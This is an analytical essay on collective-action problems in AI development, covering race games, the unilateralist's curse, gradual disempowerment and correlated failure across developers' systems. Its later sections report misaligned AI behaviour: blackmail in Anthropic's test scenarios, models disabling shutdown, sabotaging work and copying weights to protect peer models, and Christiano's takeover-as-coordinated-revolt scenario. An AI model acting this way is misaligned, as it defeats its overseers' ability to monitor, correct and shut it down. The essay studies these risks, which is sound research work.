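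A smaller advantage for the winner makes more difference in the model by Roussel and colleagues. If the loser of a safe race still gets 30% of the value of winning, evenly matched states can keep a stable pause once the loss from a catastrophe reaches about 0.8 times the value of a safe win, rather than 1.6 times. They no longer need trust once the loss reaches about 5.9 times that value, rather than 8.9 times.

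The thresholds are also lower when the states are less sure that anyone can build superintelligence, at about 0.8 and 2.2 in a winner-takes-all race. A state that pauses while its rival races then has a 32% chance of winning, compared with 18% when the states are surer, and any win is a safe one. Tan's follower has no such chance, so his result depends less on the size of the prize than on the assumption that a developer that waits has already lost.

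### How the two kinds of model fit together

The models in which restraint can be stable include an outcome that Tan leaves out, in which neither side deploys and both get 0. We can add this outcome to his example. If both developers rush to deploy and each is equally likely to be first, each averages −87.5.

| | Second holds back | Second rushes |
|---|---|---|
| First holds back | 0, 0 | −120, −55 |
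| First rushes | −55, −120 | −87.5, −87.5 |

This is a stag hunt, because a developer does better to hold back if its rival holds back (0 against −55) and to rush if its rival rushes (−87.5 against −120). Tan's comparison between leading and following applies only to a developer that expects its rival to rush. His model describes players who are already in the bad equilibrium, where both rush, and explains why neither can get out of it by acting alone.

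His thresholds are also the points where the game changes. The only one not yet mentioned is the prize above which deployment benefits the two developers as a pair. It is 350 in the original example, because together they lose 800 in the disaster.

| Game | Prize, if disaster costs each side 400 | Prize, if disaster costs each side 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmony game | below 7 | below 7 |
| Stag hunt | 7 to 179 | 7 to 350 |
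| Prisoner's dilemma | 179 to 350 | 350 to 693 |
| Deadlock (both prefer a race) | above 350 | above 693 |

The suicide region is exactly the range in which the game is a stag hunt. Tan finds that a worse disaster widens this region, and others find that it makes mutual restraint stable. They are describing the same change. For some prizes, the game shifts from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt, which has a good equilibrium as well as a bad one.

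A larger disaster also reduces the trust that the good equilibrium needs. At a prize of 100, a developer does better to hold back if it is at least 37% sure that its rival will do the same. If the disaster is a loss of 800, 16% is enough. The disaster therefore drops out of a developer's calculation only if the developer is certain that its rival will rush. But developers in Tan's model can deploy at any moment, so this trust would have to last as long as both could deploy.

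Tan attributes the difference between his model and the one by Abraham and colleagues to timing, since their countries choose before the race begins and his developers are already in it. This is partly right, because people in a race have more reason to expect their rivals to rush. But the choice in the table depends on what each side expects the other to do, and that expectation could change during a race if both sides saw evidence that the other had stopped.

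Tan also concludes that voluntary agreements to pause are unlikely to work because they don't change the payoffs. He proposes changing the payoffs through liability and prize-sharing. His conclusion holds in the prisoner's dilemma range, but in the stag hunt range a pause could last with the same payoffs if each side trusted the other to keep to it.

### The case against racing

People who want their country to race to build superintelligence usually assume that it would give its owner a decisive military advantage. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) accepts this, also assumes that states are rational and care most about survival, and argues that a race would therefore be extremely dangerous. If the winner could dominate everyone else, its rivals would have reason to go to war to stop it from winning. A race would also make loss of control more likely, and victory could undermine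 liberal democracy inside the winning country. The paper concludes that states face a "trust dilemma", another name for a stag hunt.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that a race undermines the safety research that is supposed to make it survivable. Much of this research consists of testing whether a system has dangerous abilities or hidden aims. These tests help only a developer that can stop when the results are bad, and a racing developer has given up much of its freedom to stop. They add that a technical solution to loss of control would not prevent war, or the deliberate misuse of an AI that obeys its owner.

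Rendall and colleagues name three dangers in a race: a rival may win, the race may start a war, and people may lose control of AI. War enters Tan's calculation differently from loss of control. A preventive attack is aimed at the country about to win, so a country can avoid provoking one by holding back. The expected damage from war therefore does not cancel when the country compares leading with following. In the example above, leading was better than following by 65. A 17% chance that leading would provoke a war as bad as the AI disaster would be enough to make following better, even for a country certain that its rival would otherwise deploy.

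However, the threat of attack may not be very strong. Rendall and colleagues observe that policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have concrete evidence of it, and that it is hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear-armed rival over research that looks harmless. They think an attack would become much more likely if one side could see that the other's AI was rapidly improving itself. By then, the leading country might be very close to deploying its AI.

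## One careless developer, or many small deployments

Most of the race models have only two players. When there are more, the danger depends on how their decisions combine. One careless developer might be enough to cause a loss of control, however careful the others are, or each developer might add only a little to a danger that none of them causes alone.

### Three ways that efforts combine

A public good is something that everyone enjoys whether or not they contributed to it. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, distinguished three rules for how much of it a group gets. The group gets the sum of its members' contributions under the total-effort rule, the smallest contribution under the weakest-link rule, and the largest under the best-effort rule.

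The economist Scott Barrett gives an example of each in Resources' *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods*. The climate depends on the total emissions of all countries. Eradicating smallpox needed every country's help, because the disease could have survived in any one of them. The last endemic case was in Somalia in 1977, and failing to isolate that patient and vaccinate his contacts could have kept the disease alive. Deflecting an asteroid would take one successful mission, and Barrett thinks a single country would pay for it alone if it had to.

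In an invented example, five developers can each pay 2 to be careful, and full safety is worth 5 to each of them.

| | What a developer gains from its own care | When it pays |
|---|---|---|
| Total effort | 1, from removing a fifth of the danger | never |
| Weakest link | 5 if the other four are careful, otherwise nothing | if it trusts all four |
| Best effort | 5 if nobody else is careful, otherwise nothing | if it expects nobody else to |

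Under the total-effort rule, the developers face a prisoner's dilemma. No developer is careful, although each would be 3 units better off if all were. Under the weakest-link rule, they face a stag hunt, in which being careful is worthwhile for a developer only if it is at least 40% sure that all four others will be careful too. If the others choose independently, it must be about 80% sure of each, or about 95% sure if there are twenty developers in total. Under the best-effort rule, one careful developer is enough, but each would rather another developer be the careful one.

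Hirshleifer showed that groups fall less far short of what they need under the weakest-link rule than under the total-effort rule, and furthest short under the best-effort rule. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) confirmed the pattern. Hirshleifer thought it explained why people are so unselfish in disasters, when survival may depend on everyone doing their duty. This is encouraging for a weakest-link risk, but only if everyone wants the same result and sees how to get it. One developer that cares less than the others, or misjudges the danger, can still undo their work.

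### Which rule fits uncontrolled AI

De Neufville and Baum define collective action broadly, as two or more agents' actions that combine in some way to achieve a result. According to their paper's summary, the difficulty of collective action depends on how many actors' effort is needed, whether providers can restrict a good to those who pay, and whether using the good leaves less for others. They find that government regulation, private markets and self-organisation cannot each solve every such problem in AI, and suggest a mix of the three.

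*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) applies the three rules to different parts of AI safety. In the paper, shared standards for safety assessment depend on total effort, because broad participation is needed to stop developers from moving to places with laxer rules. Monitoring follows the weakest-link rule, because unsafe development anywhere could endanger everyone. Research breakthroughs, such as better ways to prove mathematically that a system meets its specification, follow the best-effort rule.

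An uncontrolled AI is a weakest-link risk if a single escape can ruin everyone and nobody can contain it. If other people can contain each escape, but only after it does some damage, the damage adds up across developers and the problem is closer to total effort. The best-effort rule would apply if one safe and powerful system could protect everybody, for example by detecting and stopping dangerous systems.

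That hope is attractive because one careful developer would be enough. But the protective system would have to arrive before the dangerous one, so the result would depend on the fastest developer, which may not be the most careful. That developer would also have to keep control of a system strong enough to defeat all the others. And any developer that believes it can build the protective system has a reason to race, which is another case of the saviour premium.

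A developer could instead discover a reliable method for controlling AI and share that method with everyone. This more modest hope doesn't require a system that polices the world. Only one team would have to find the method, but every developer would still have to use it, so the weakest-link rule would apply again if the method were expensive or slow. Blomquist and colleagues add that safety research often improves AI's abilities too, which makes countries reluctant to share it with rivals.

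### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose five developers all want what is best for the world, and each independently judges whether a new kind of system is safe. If the system is dangerous, each developer has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all five judge it correctly is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so there is a 41% chance that at least one deploys it.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this the unilateralist's curse. If N agents can each act alone, and each has an independent chance p of mistaking a harmful action for a good one, the chance that at least one takes it is 1 − (1 − p)^N. This can happen even if the agents are unselfish, have no bias towards action and judge well on average, because the most optimistic of them decides what happens. Similarly, the winner of an auction tends to be the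 bidder who most overestimated the prize's value.

One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who brought rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many people could have done the same, but the country had virtually no wild rabbits until Austin decided that a few "could do little harm". The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) applies the curse to the companies building the most advanced AI, and says it would remain even if they were purely altruistic. The curse therefore differs from a race, because it can arise even when no developer wants to get ahead of the others and each would be glad to learn that it was wrong. It also differs from the case of a single developer with a misleading test, because adding developers makes the mistake more likely even if each is as competent as before.

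### How to lift the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose that anyone in this position should become less willing to act alone, and describe three ways to do so. The simplest is to share evidence and reasoning before deciding. This may fail if people still disagree after full discussion, or if the evidence is dangerous to share.

Agents can also correct their own estimates without talking to one another. Each works out what the action would be worth if its own estimate were the highest, as a sensible bidder does in an auction. In the paper's example, the values of possible projects and the errors in agents' estimates both vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. If only one agent can act, it should go ahead when its estimate is above zero. With two agents, each should require an estimate above 0.54, and with four, above 1.

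Learning what other developers concluded can drastically change a developer's estimate of whether a system is safe. Suppose the system is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and each developer's tests are right 90% of the time. A developer whose tests indicated that the system is safe can be 90% confident that it is. If the developer then learns that four other developers' tests, equally accurate and independent, indicated that it is dangerous, the chance that the system is safe falls to about 1 in 730.

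The remaining option is to leave the decision to the group, a policy "The Unilateralist's Curse" sums up as "comply in action, defy in thought". If the five developers vote and abide by the majority, a dangerous system gets through only if at least three are wrong. The chance of that is just under 1%, compared with 41% when each decides alone. Even letting one arbitrarily chosen developer decide for all five would reduce the risk to 10%. Biologists, for example, acted as a group in 1974, when they stopped certain experiments with recombinant DNA until they could agree on safety guidelines, which they did at the Asilomar conference the following February.

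National laws may only move the problem from developers to countries. If each country decides whether its companies may deploy a system, the country with the most favourable view of the system is the most likely to allow it. Putting the decision to a vote among capable developers would leave out anyone who thought the technology too dangerous to develop, as well as the many people it would affect.

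Requiring everyone's consent produces the opposite error. If a good treaty needs five signatures and each country has a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting it, the treaty has a 41% chance of failing. A majority rule avoids both problems, but only if the losing side obeys it.

### When the curse is weaker

The 41% figure holds only if the developers' errors are independent. If all five rely on the same flawed test, they will tend to be wrong together. The chance that somebody deploys is then nearer 10%, but a vote would do little to lower it. The model also assumes that an action has the same value whoever takes it, although one developer might run a dangerous system much more safely than another.

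*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that whether agents suffer the unilateralist's curse depends on how they reason. Developers that allow for their own fallibility can avoid much of it. But in a race, it is hard to know why a rival has not deployed its system. The rival may have judged it dangerous, or may not have finished building it.

A more basic objection is that people acting alone have often done good, and *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends them. One example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War, although most of his colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and colleagues discuss his case and reply that we may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have discouraged independent action too strongly for other reasons. That leaves open how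 cautious people should be in general, but the case for caution is stronger when an action is irreversible, since a developer that wrongly holds back a safe AI can usually deploy it later.

### As more developers become capable

Carlsmith points out that the number of developers able to build a dangerous system is likely to grow. Caution among today's leading developers would then protect the world only until less careful developers caught up. The table shows the chance that at least one developer deploys a dangerous system, assuming their errors are independent.

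| Number of developers | Each has a 10% chance of error | Each has a 1% chance of error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% |
| 5 | 41% | 5% |
| 20 | 88% | 18% |
| 50 | over 99% | 39% |

To keep the total risk at 5%, five developers must each have an error rate of about 1%, and twenty must each have a rate of about 0.26%. Newcomers would therefore have to be more reliable than the pioneers were, even though they may well have less money and experience.

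An imperfect protective system would still help. Suppose it stopped four out of five dangerous deployments. With twenty developers and a 10% chance of error each, the risk would fall from 88% to 33%, which is still more than three times the risk from one developer with no such protection.

Merging developers would also reduce the risk. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation can make society better off under some conditions. But Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* concludes, with great uncertainty, that a single project would probably be worse overall because it would concentrate power. In the example, merging five equally reliable developers lowers the risk from 41% to 10%, whereas a binding vote among them lowers it to under 1%. Five developers are therefore dangerous because any of them can go ahead alone. When they have to decide together, they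 have more chances to catch a mistake than one developer has.

### When no single deployment does the damage

People could also lose control without any dramatic escape. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that the economy, culture and governments serve people reasonably well because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and because they need people to do the work. For example, a government that relies on taxes from its citizens' labour has a reason to keep those citizens productive and fairly content.

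AI could weaken both kinds of influence. As it becomes better and cheaper than human workers, companies give it more tasks, and then decisions such as whom to hire and where to invest. Companies that keep close human supervision become slower and more expensive than their competitors. People stop training for work they expect AI to take over, which makes the switch to AI harder to avoid. Wages fall as a share of income, and consumers have less influence over what the economy produces.

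Companies that profit from AI can then use their money to influence laws and public opinion in its favour. A government funded by taxes on AI profits needs its citizens less, and could use AI to shape what they believe. In the milder outcome, people remain prosperous but no longer control the economy's direction. In the worst, AI systems outbid them for land and energy until they struggle to meet basic needs.

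The companies are in the same trap as Hardin's herdsmen. Suppose 1,000 companies can each gain 1 by handing their purchasing decisions to AI. Each handover reduces human influence by an amount worth 5, and the companies share that loss equally. A company that hands over its purchasing therefore gains 1 and loses only 0.005 from its own handover. If all 1,000 do so, each gains 1 and loses 5. A company that holds out alone gives up the gain of 1, still loses almost 5, and may go out of business.

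The argument that losing control hurts the developer first does not apply here, because every AI may do exactly what its owner asks, earn its owner a profit every year and remain easy to switch off. Better foresight would not be enough either, because a company that correctly predicted the whole process would still gain by taking part. Kulveit and colleagues therefore say that making individual systems do what their designers intend would not solve the problem.

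*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* makes a similar point with a group of friends on their way to a restaurant. It can be easier to persuade the whole group to go elsewhere than to persuade one person to leave the group. Likewise, shutting down one AI system or company may be harder than changing the conditions that all systems and companies face, and may achieve less.

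### Doubts about gradual disempowerment

History gives some reason to doubt the thesis. By Kulveit and colleagues' own figures, workers' share of American national income has stayed at around 60% for over a century, despite enormous automation. They answer that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to do the more complex work, whereas AI may eventually do nearly all mental work. The distinction is reasonable, but it makes the thesis a forecast about much more capable AI, with little support from past automation.

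It is also unclear whether institutions look after people mainly because they need their labour. Retired people in democracies do little paid work, yet they have pensions and considerable political power. But they have working relatives, and most workers expect to retire, so retirees might lose that position if hardly anyone worked. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that we have never seen a society that could do without human labour, which makes the claim hard to test.

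Perhaps the strongest objection is that people would notice and respond. The companies in the example cannot escape the trap one at a time, but a government can tax or limit all of them at once, and citizens could still vote during the change. AI systems that served their users well could also explain what was happening and help people to organise. Hanson's answer to Christiano, that governments and courts would have AI about as capable as the companies' AI, supports this objection. Kulveit and colleagues reply that the companies would be influencing governments and voters throughout. A country that limited AI might also fall behind one that did not. So the thesis depends on people's political influence fading before they use it, and the paper explains how that could happen but does not show that it is likely.

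Finally, people can hand over decisions without losing control. Shareholders leave nearly all decisions to managers and still receive the profits. If a few owners kept real authority over their AI systems, the result would be a concentration of human power, and the incentives would change too. Suppose three companies made all the handovers in the example and shared all the damage. Each handover would then do the company responsible about 1.7 in damage and bring it a gain of 1, so self-interest would be enough to stop it. If most of the damage fell on the public instead, the three companies would have an incentive to continue.

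## Whether every developer's systems could fail together

AI developers train their systems by similar methods on much the same text, so the systems might all go out of control together. This could be better or worse for the world than if each system's risk were independent, depending on whether the systems still under control could stop one that wasn't.

### Three routes to a joint failure

The simplest way for every developer's systems to fail together is through a common cause. If every developer uses a training method that sometimes gives systems hidden aims, or a test that fails to reveal them, every company's products can have the same flaw. The systems could then fail together without influencing one another, if they meet similar conditions or reach the level of ability at which the flaw starts to matter.

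Systems could also fail in a chain reaction, with one failure causing the next. In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano imagines a world that relies on AI to run companies, police forces and armies. At some point people could no longer recover from what he calls a "correlated automation failure". He expects it to begin when the world is already vulnerable, for example during a war or a serious cyberattack. The shock makes a few systems malfunction. The disruption puts other systems in situations unlike any they were trained on, so these fail too, and frightened people make matters worse. Some of the systems he imagines also seek influence for themselves. They behave well while that is the best way to gain influence, and stop once the collapse offers a better way.

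The third route is for systems to act together. Christiano (2023), in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, says that a single misbehaving AI is generally not a problem in a world full of AI systems, because the others would oppose it or alert people. But if they all have the same problem, each faces a choice similar to deciding whether to join a revolt. Suppose a misaligned system values a successful takeover at 10, continued obedience at 4 and a failed attempt at 0. It then does better by joining only if it thinks the chance of success is above 40%. This is a stag hunt, with one equilibrium in which every system obeys and another in which they all rebel.

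A shock that weakens human control could move the systems from the first equilibrium to the second. Once a few systems join in, success looks more likely, and others follow. They may not need a secret plan if they assess the situation the same way. Christiano called such conclusions plausible, at "tens of percent", rather than very likely. He also thought people would probably have been fine in 2023 even if every deep-learning system had turned on them at once.

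### Whether advanced systems will be alike

There are economic reasons to expect advanced systems to resemble one another. Training a leading system costs far more than running it, so its developer will probably adapt copies of it to new jobs rather than train a separate system for each. Most other organisations will find it cheaper to buy access than to compete. A rival that trains its own system has reason to copy a method that already works, because a failed training run is expensive. Developers also use existing systems to help build new ones, and the new systems could inherit the flaws of the old.

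Less cautious developers might try different methods once it becomes cheaper to enter the field. By then, though, the leaders' systems should be considerably more capable, so the newcomers' systems might pose less danger. If this is right, nearly all of the most capable systems will be safe or nearly all will be unsafe, and it will matter a great deal whether the first one is safe.

But systems with the same design can have different aims. Developers adapt them to different work with different data, and this last stage of training may strongly affect what a system tries to do. One could reply that a very capable system can already do most tasks, and that the last stage only shows it which one to perform. Nobody knows which view is right for systems much more capable than today's. Developers could also change their methods after an early system visibly misbehaved, so similar systems might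 later diverge.

Similarity between systems clearly raises the risk that they fail from a common cause. It is less clear that similarity would help them act together, because identical copies could still have different goals, with each aiming to complete its own task or preserve itself. People are also built much alike and often fail to cooperate.

### What correlation does to the risk

Suppose each of five developers deploys a system with a 5% chance of escaping control. If the escapes are independent, the chance of at least one escape is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, and the chance of all five is 0.05⁵, or about 3 in 10 million. If one flaw causes every escape, so that either all five systems escape or none does, both chances are 5%.

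The next table adds two cases. In the "partly shared" column, a flaw common to all five systems accounts for 2 of each system's 5 percentage points of risk, and the rest is independent. In the last column, each system has an independent 5% chance of failing on its own, and any failure makes all the others fail.

| Escapes needed for a catastrophe | Independent | Partly shared | Fully shared | Chain reaction |
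|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 23% | 16% | 5% | 23% |
| Two | 2.3% | 2.9% | 5% | 23% |
| Three | 0.1% | 2.0% | 5% | 23% |
| All five | 3 in 10 million | 2.0% | 5% | 23% |

A common cause makes the world safer if one escape is enough for a catastrophe, because the five risks overlap, but more dangerous if two or more are needed. Even a small chance of a common flaw matters a great deal if the sound systems can contain the rogue ones. A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw that affects every developer's systems would make a failure of all five about 3,000 times as likely as if failures were independent. A chain reaction is the worst case in every row, because the world is exposed to all five risks and also loses the systems that could have contained the rogue ones.

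The average number of escapes is 0.25 whether the escapes are independent or all share one cause. So if people can contain every escape and the damage from each one adds up, correlation doesn't change the average damage, but it concentrates the damage in fewer, larger disasters.

One escaped system would be enough for humans to lose control if it were so far ahead of the rest that none could stop it. One might also be enough if attack were much easier than defence. A rogue system that released a deadly virus could do terrible harm even if a hundred trustworthy systems started on a vaccine the same day. Containing a rogue system is more plausible if several developers have systems of similar ability, and if AI already does much of the world's monitoring and policing, as Christiano expects.

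We can compare the risks without knowing which of these is right. Let s be the chance that one escape is enough, and suppose that otherwise all five are needed. The risk is then about 0.23s if escapes are independent and 5% if they are fully shared, so correlation raises the total risk unless s is above about 22%. Someone who expects one very powerful system to appear suddenly may well put s higher than that. For anyone who hopes sound AI systems will keep the others in check, correlation is one of the main things to worry about.

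### Mistakes that models share

Language models from different companies often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each, pairs drawn from 71 models agreed 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On a second set of questions, mostly with nine wrong answers each, pairs drawn from 349 models agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

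Related models made more similar errors. One of Meta's models, which can process images, was based on an earlier text-only model, and when both were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time. This suggests that a model can repeat the errors of the one it was built from. But a Google model and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer over 99% of the time when both were wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

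A second opinion is less useful when it shares the first one's mistakes. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which every firm interviews the quarter of applicants that its language model ranks highest. If 20 firms ranked applicants independently, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) uses a measure of similarity that adjusts for how often accurate models agree simply because both are right. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time would both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so in a simple version of the measure their expected agreement is 82%. The score is the share of the remaining 18 percentage points that their actual agreement covers. Two models with that accuracy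 that agree on 91% of questions would score 9/18, or 0.5. The full version also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence.

Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with other developers' models in the same group. The more capable models made more similar mistakes. Excluding models from the same developer makes it less likely that direct copying explains the trend, though companies can train on one another's outputs.

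The same paper tested models as judges of other models' answers and found that each of nine judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to its own. One judge, from Alibaba's Qwen family, marked a smaller Qwen model's answers correct 71% of the time and a Meta Llama model's 67%, although the Llama model scored 51% on the multiple-choice version of the test and the smaller Qwen model 41%. A developer that uses another company's model to check its own may therefore get less independent scrutiny than it expects.

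### How much of the similarity is real

Models may also fail together because some questions are hard. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the kind of data used in both 2025 papers in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*. Once they allowed for each question's difficulty, most of the unexplained agreement disappeared, and in some cases models agreed slightly less than expected. Nikhil Garg had also worked on the paper by Kim and colleagues.

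The only way to tell which questions are hard, though, is to see which ones models get wrong. If all the models share a blind spot, the questions in it look hard and the blind spot goes undetected. When Jo and colleagues looked only at OpenAI's models, the models seemed unrelated to one another, but they seemed more alike once other companies' models were added for comparison. On one of the two sets of questions, they could not tell whether the models were really alike. On the other, which had many more models, they found clusters that seemed to follow the models' origins and concluded that some of the similarity was real.

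Which explanation is correct may not matter much for the risk of joint failure. Suppose half of all questions are easy enough that two models always get them right, and each model independently gets 40% of the others wrong. Each model is then wrong on 20% of questions overall, and both are wrong on 8%. If all questions were equally hard, both would be wrong on only 4%. The extra overlap arises without either model copying the other, because the same questions are hard for both. If controlling a very capable AI is hard for every developer, that difficulty is itself a common cause of failure.

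*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 yes-or-no questions. Their errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. The paper suggests overlapping training data, similar training on human feedback and similar designs as causes. This evidence has a different weakness, because some correlation is unavoidable when forecasters face the same surprises. If two careful forecasters each give an event a 50% chance and it happens, both are wrong by the same amount in the same direction.

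### Whether a second system helps

The best evidence comes from programming, where using several independent versions as a safeguard is decades old. In a 1986 experiment, 27 programmers at two universities wrote the same missile-defence program without talking to one another. Their programs failed on the same inputs much more often than chance would predict. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents from several companies in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). Of 69 programs, 48 passed an initial check, and each ran on a million test cases. Two or more programs failed on the same case 429 times, compared with an expected 115 if the failures had been independent.

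Combining programs still helped considerably. The average program failed 387 times. When Ron and colleagues formed groups of three and took the majority answer, the average fell to 131, and more than two-thirds of the groups never failed. If the programs had failed independently, the average would have been below one. Many of the shared failures involved difficult or ambiguous parts of the instructions, so using a different company's agent or another programming language only partly prevented them.

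Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, reached a similar result with twelve models and 224 programming problems. A majority vote among five programs raised the share of problems solved from 88% to 91%. That was 44% of the improvement expected if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from the same model, the figure was below 30%.

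Choosing models for their differences also helps a little. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models' responses to open-ended questions by testing how well a program could compress them together, since texts that share a lot of structure compress well together. Pairs whose responses had less in common also shared somewhat fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated tests. A majority vote among five models chosen for their differing responses gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for equally capable groups. They think the benefit was small partly because the models, from 20 providers, were so similar to begin with.

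So the middle columns of the table are more realistic than the first. Systems from several companies offer some protection against one another's ordinary mistakes, but much less than they would if they failed independently.

### When models misbehave in the same way

Tests of deliberate misbehaviour are closer to an attempt to escape control than wrong answers in a chemistry quiz are. In 2025 Anthropic placed models in invented situations where they could achieve their goals only by doing harm. VentureBeat reported that leading models from major companies resorted to blackmail in 65% to 96% of trials in one such situation. According to Fortune (2025), the researchers took the consistency across companies as a sign of a more fundamental risk rather than a fault in any one company's methods.

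The situations were deliberately extreme. Anthropic said that the models usually preferred ethical ways to reach their goals when those were available, and that it knew of no cases of the misbehavior in real use at the time. The scenario itself was therefore an important common cause, but real situations can be common causes too. Suppose five unconnected systems look safe in ordinary use, but some unusual crisis leads each of them, independently, to misbehave 96% of the time. All five would then misbehave together in about 82% of such crises.

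*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* is more relevant to systems acting together. It found that every model tested, including models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and three Chinese developers, sometimes misbehaved to protect another model. Some deliberately made errors in their work, disabled a shutdown process or copied a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) elsewhere. An AI system that protects the system it is supposed to monitor is an unreliable monitor, even if the two never agreed to cooperate. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 did coordinate with one another, but they all belonged to one developer.

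### What shared mistakes can tell us about loss of control

Evidence about ordinary mistakes is most useful for testing whether different developers' systems fail independently. If companies with different staff, designs and computers still produce models with the same blind spots, the number of companies is a poor measure of the number of safeguards. The likely causes, such as similar data and training methods, could also produce similar unwanted aims. An AI monitor's ordinary mistakes also matter directly, because a monitor that overlooks the same faulty code or false argument as the system it checks may miss an escape.

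The evidence is much weaker on how likely developers are to lose control of their systems together. A model usually gets a quiz question wrong because it lacks some knowledge or reasons badly, whereas an uncontrolled AI pursues an aim that its developer did not intend. Two models could know the same things and make the same errors but have different aims, and two models with very different knowledge could both have learned to deceive their developers.

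Language models make enough ordinary mistakes for researchers to compare thousands of them, but nobody has seen even one full loss of control. In the table, the chance that all five systems escape depends almost entirely on how much of the 5% they share, and quiz results cannot show whether that part is 2 percentage points or 0.02. Quizzes also test each model separately, so they provide little evidence about chain reactions. Tieman and Markou leave open whether their results apply when models pass messages and code to one another, and note that shared biases could build up in such systems.

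Christiano expected that if hidden aims of this kind were a real problem, researchers would probably see clear evidence in the laboratory first. He also worried that if developers train their systems to avoid every small misdeed they catch, the systems might learn to misbehave only on a scale that nobody can correct.

### Whether safety techniques fail in the same conditions

Developers hope to be safe by using several techniques at once, so that if one fails, another still works. Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much this depends on whether the techniques fail independently. Ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time would all fail once in 10 billion times if their failures were independent. If they all failed in the same conditions, the risk would still be 10%, the same as with one technique.

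Dung and Mai compared seven techniques for giving AI systems the aims that developers intend:

- **Human feedback:** people rate a system's answers, and training steers it towards the ones they prefer.
- **AI feedback:** another AI does the rating, following written principles.
- **Weak-to-strong training:** a less capable supervisor trains a more capable system.
- **Debate:** two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge.
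- **Representation engineering:** researchers find and alter the patterns inside a model that correspond to traits such as honesty.
- **Scientist AI:** developers build a system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals.
- **Iterated amplification:** a person splits hard tasks into easier ones for weaker AIs, and their combined work trains a stronger one.

They then asked whether each technique might fail under each of seven conditions. Three are that the technique costs more than developers are willing to pay, that AI abilities jump suddenly or become extreme, and that systems learn early in training to fake good behaviour. The other four are that systems collude, that training on one narrow bad habit makes them misbehave much more widely, that judging a task is no easier than doing it, and that safety training carries over to new situations in dangerous ways.

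| Technique | Conditions in which it may fail | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | 5 | 0 |
| AI feedback | 6 | 0 |
| Weak-to-strong training | 6 | 0 |
| Debate | 5 | 1 |
| Representation engineering | 2 | 0 |
| Scientist AI | 1 | 2 |
| Iterated amplification | 2 | 0 |

The first three techniques are easy to add to current training methods, and they share five weaknesses. A company that uses all three therefore has much less protection than it seems, and if its rivals use them too, the same conditions could make all of their safeguards fail. Six of the seven techniques may fail if safety training carries over badly to new situations. Debate and representation engineering have only that weakness clearly in common, so Dung and Mai recommend research on combining them.

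Dung and Mai describe their analysis as exploratory, and it rests on their reading of the literature rather than on experiments. Some of their ratings are debatable. For instance, they warn in the text that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, but their table lists it as safe from both. Counting conditions also doesn't show how likely each one is. Still, a developer would need some reason to believe that its safeguards fail independently before multiplying their failure rates together.

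### When holding back spares nobody

Correlated failure creates a collective-action problem only if the damage spreads beyond each system's own developer. If five developers each deploy a system with a 5% chance of escaping, and one escape is enough to ruin everybody, the total risk depends on whether the escapes are independent. If they are, the fifth developer can reduce the risk from 23% to 19% by holding back. If all the escapes would come from the same flaw, the risk is 5% whether the fifth developer deploys or not. Holding back then protects no one, including itself, as in the race where the harm from a disaster cancels out of each side's calculation. Only restraint by all five would remove the risk, so the case for acting together is stronger than when escapes are independent, even though the total risk is smaller.

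If well-behaved AI systems can contain a rogue one, a developer may help more by building its systems differently from others' than by holding back. But if each developer chooses the method that is best for itself, the group may not end up with the best mix of methods. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites a 2021 result by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan about organisations that use the same scoring rule to make decisions. The rule can look like the best choice to each organisation and still leave society worse off than if they had used noisier, independent judgements.

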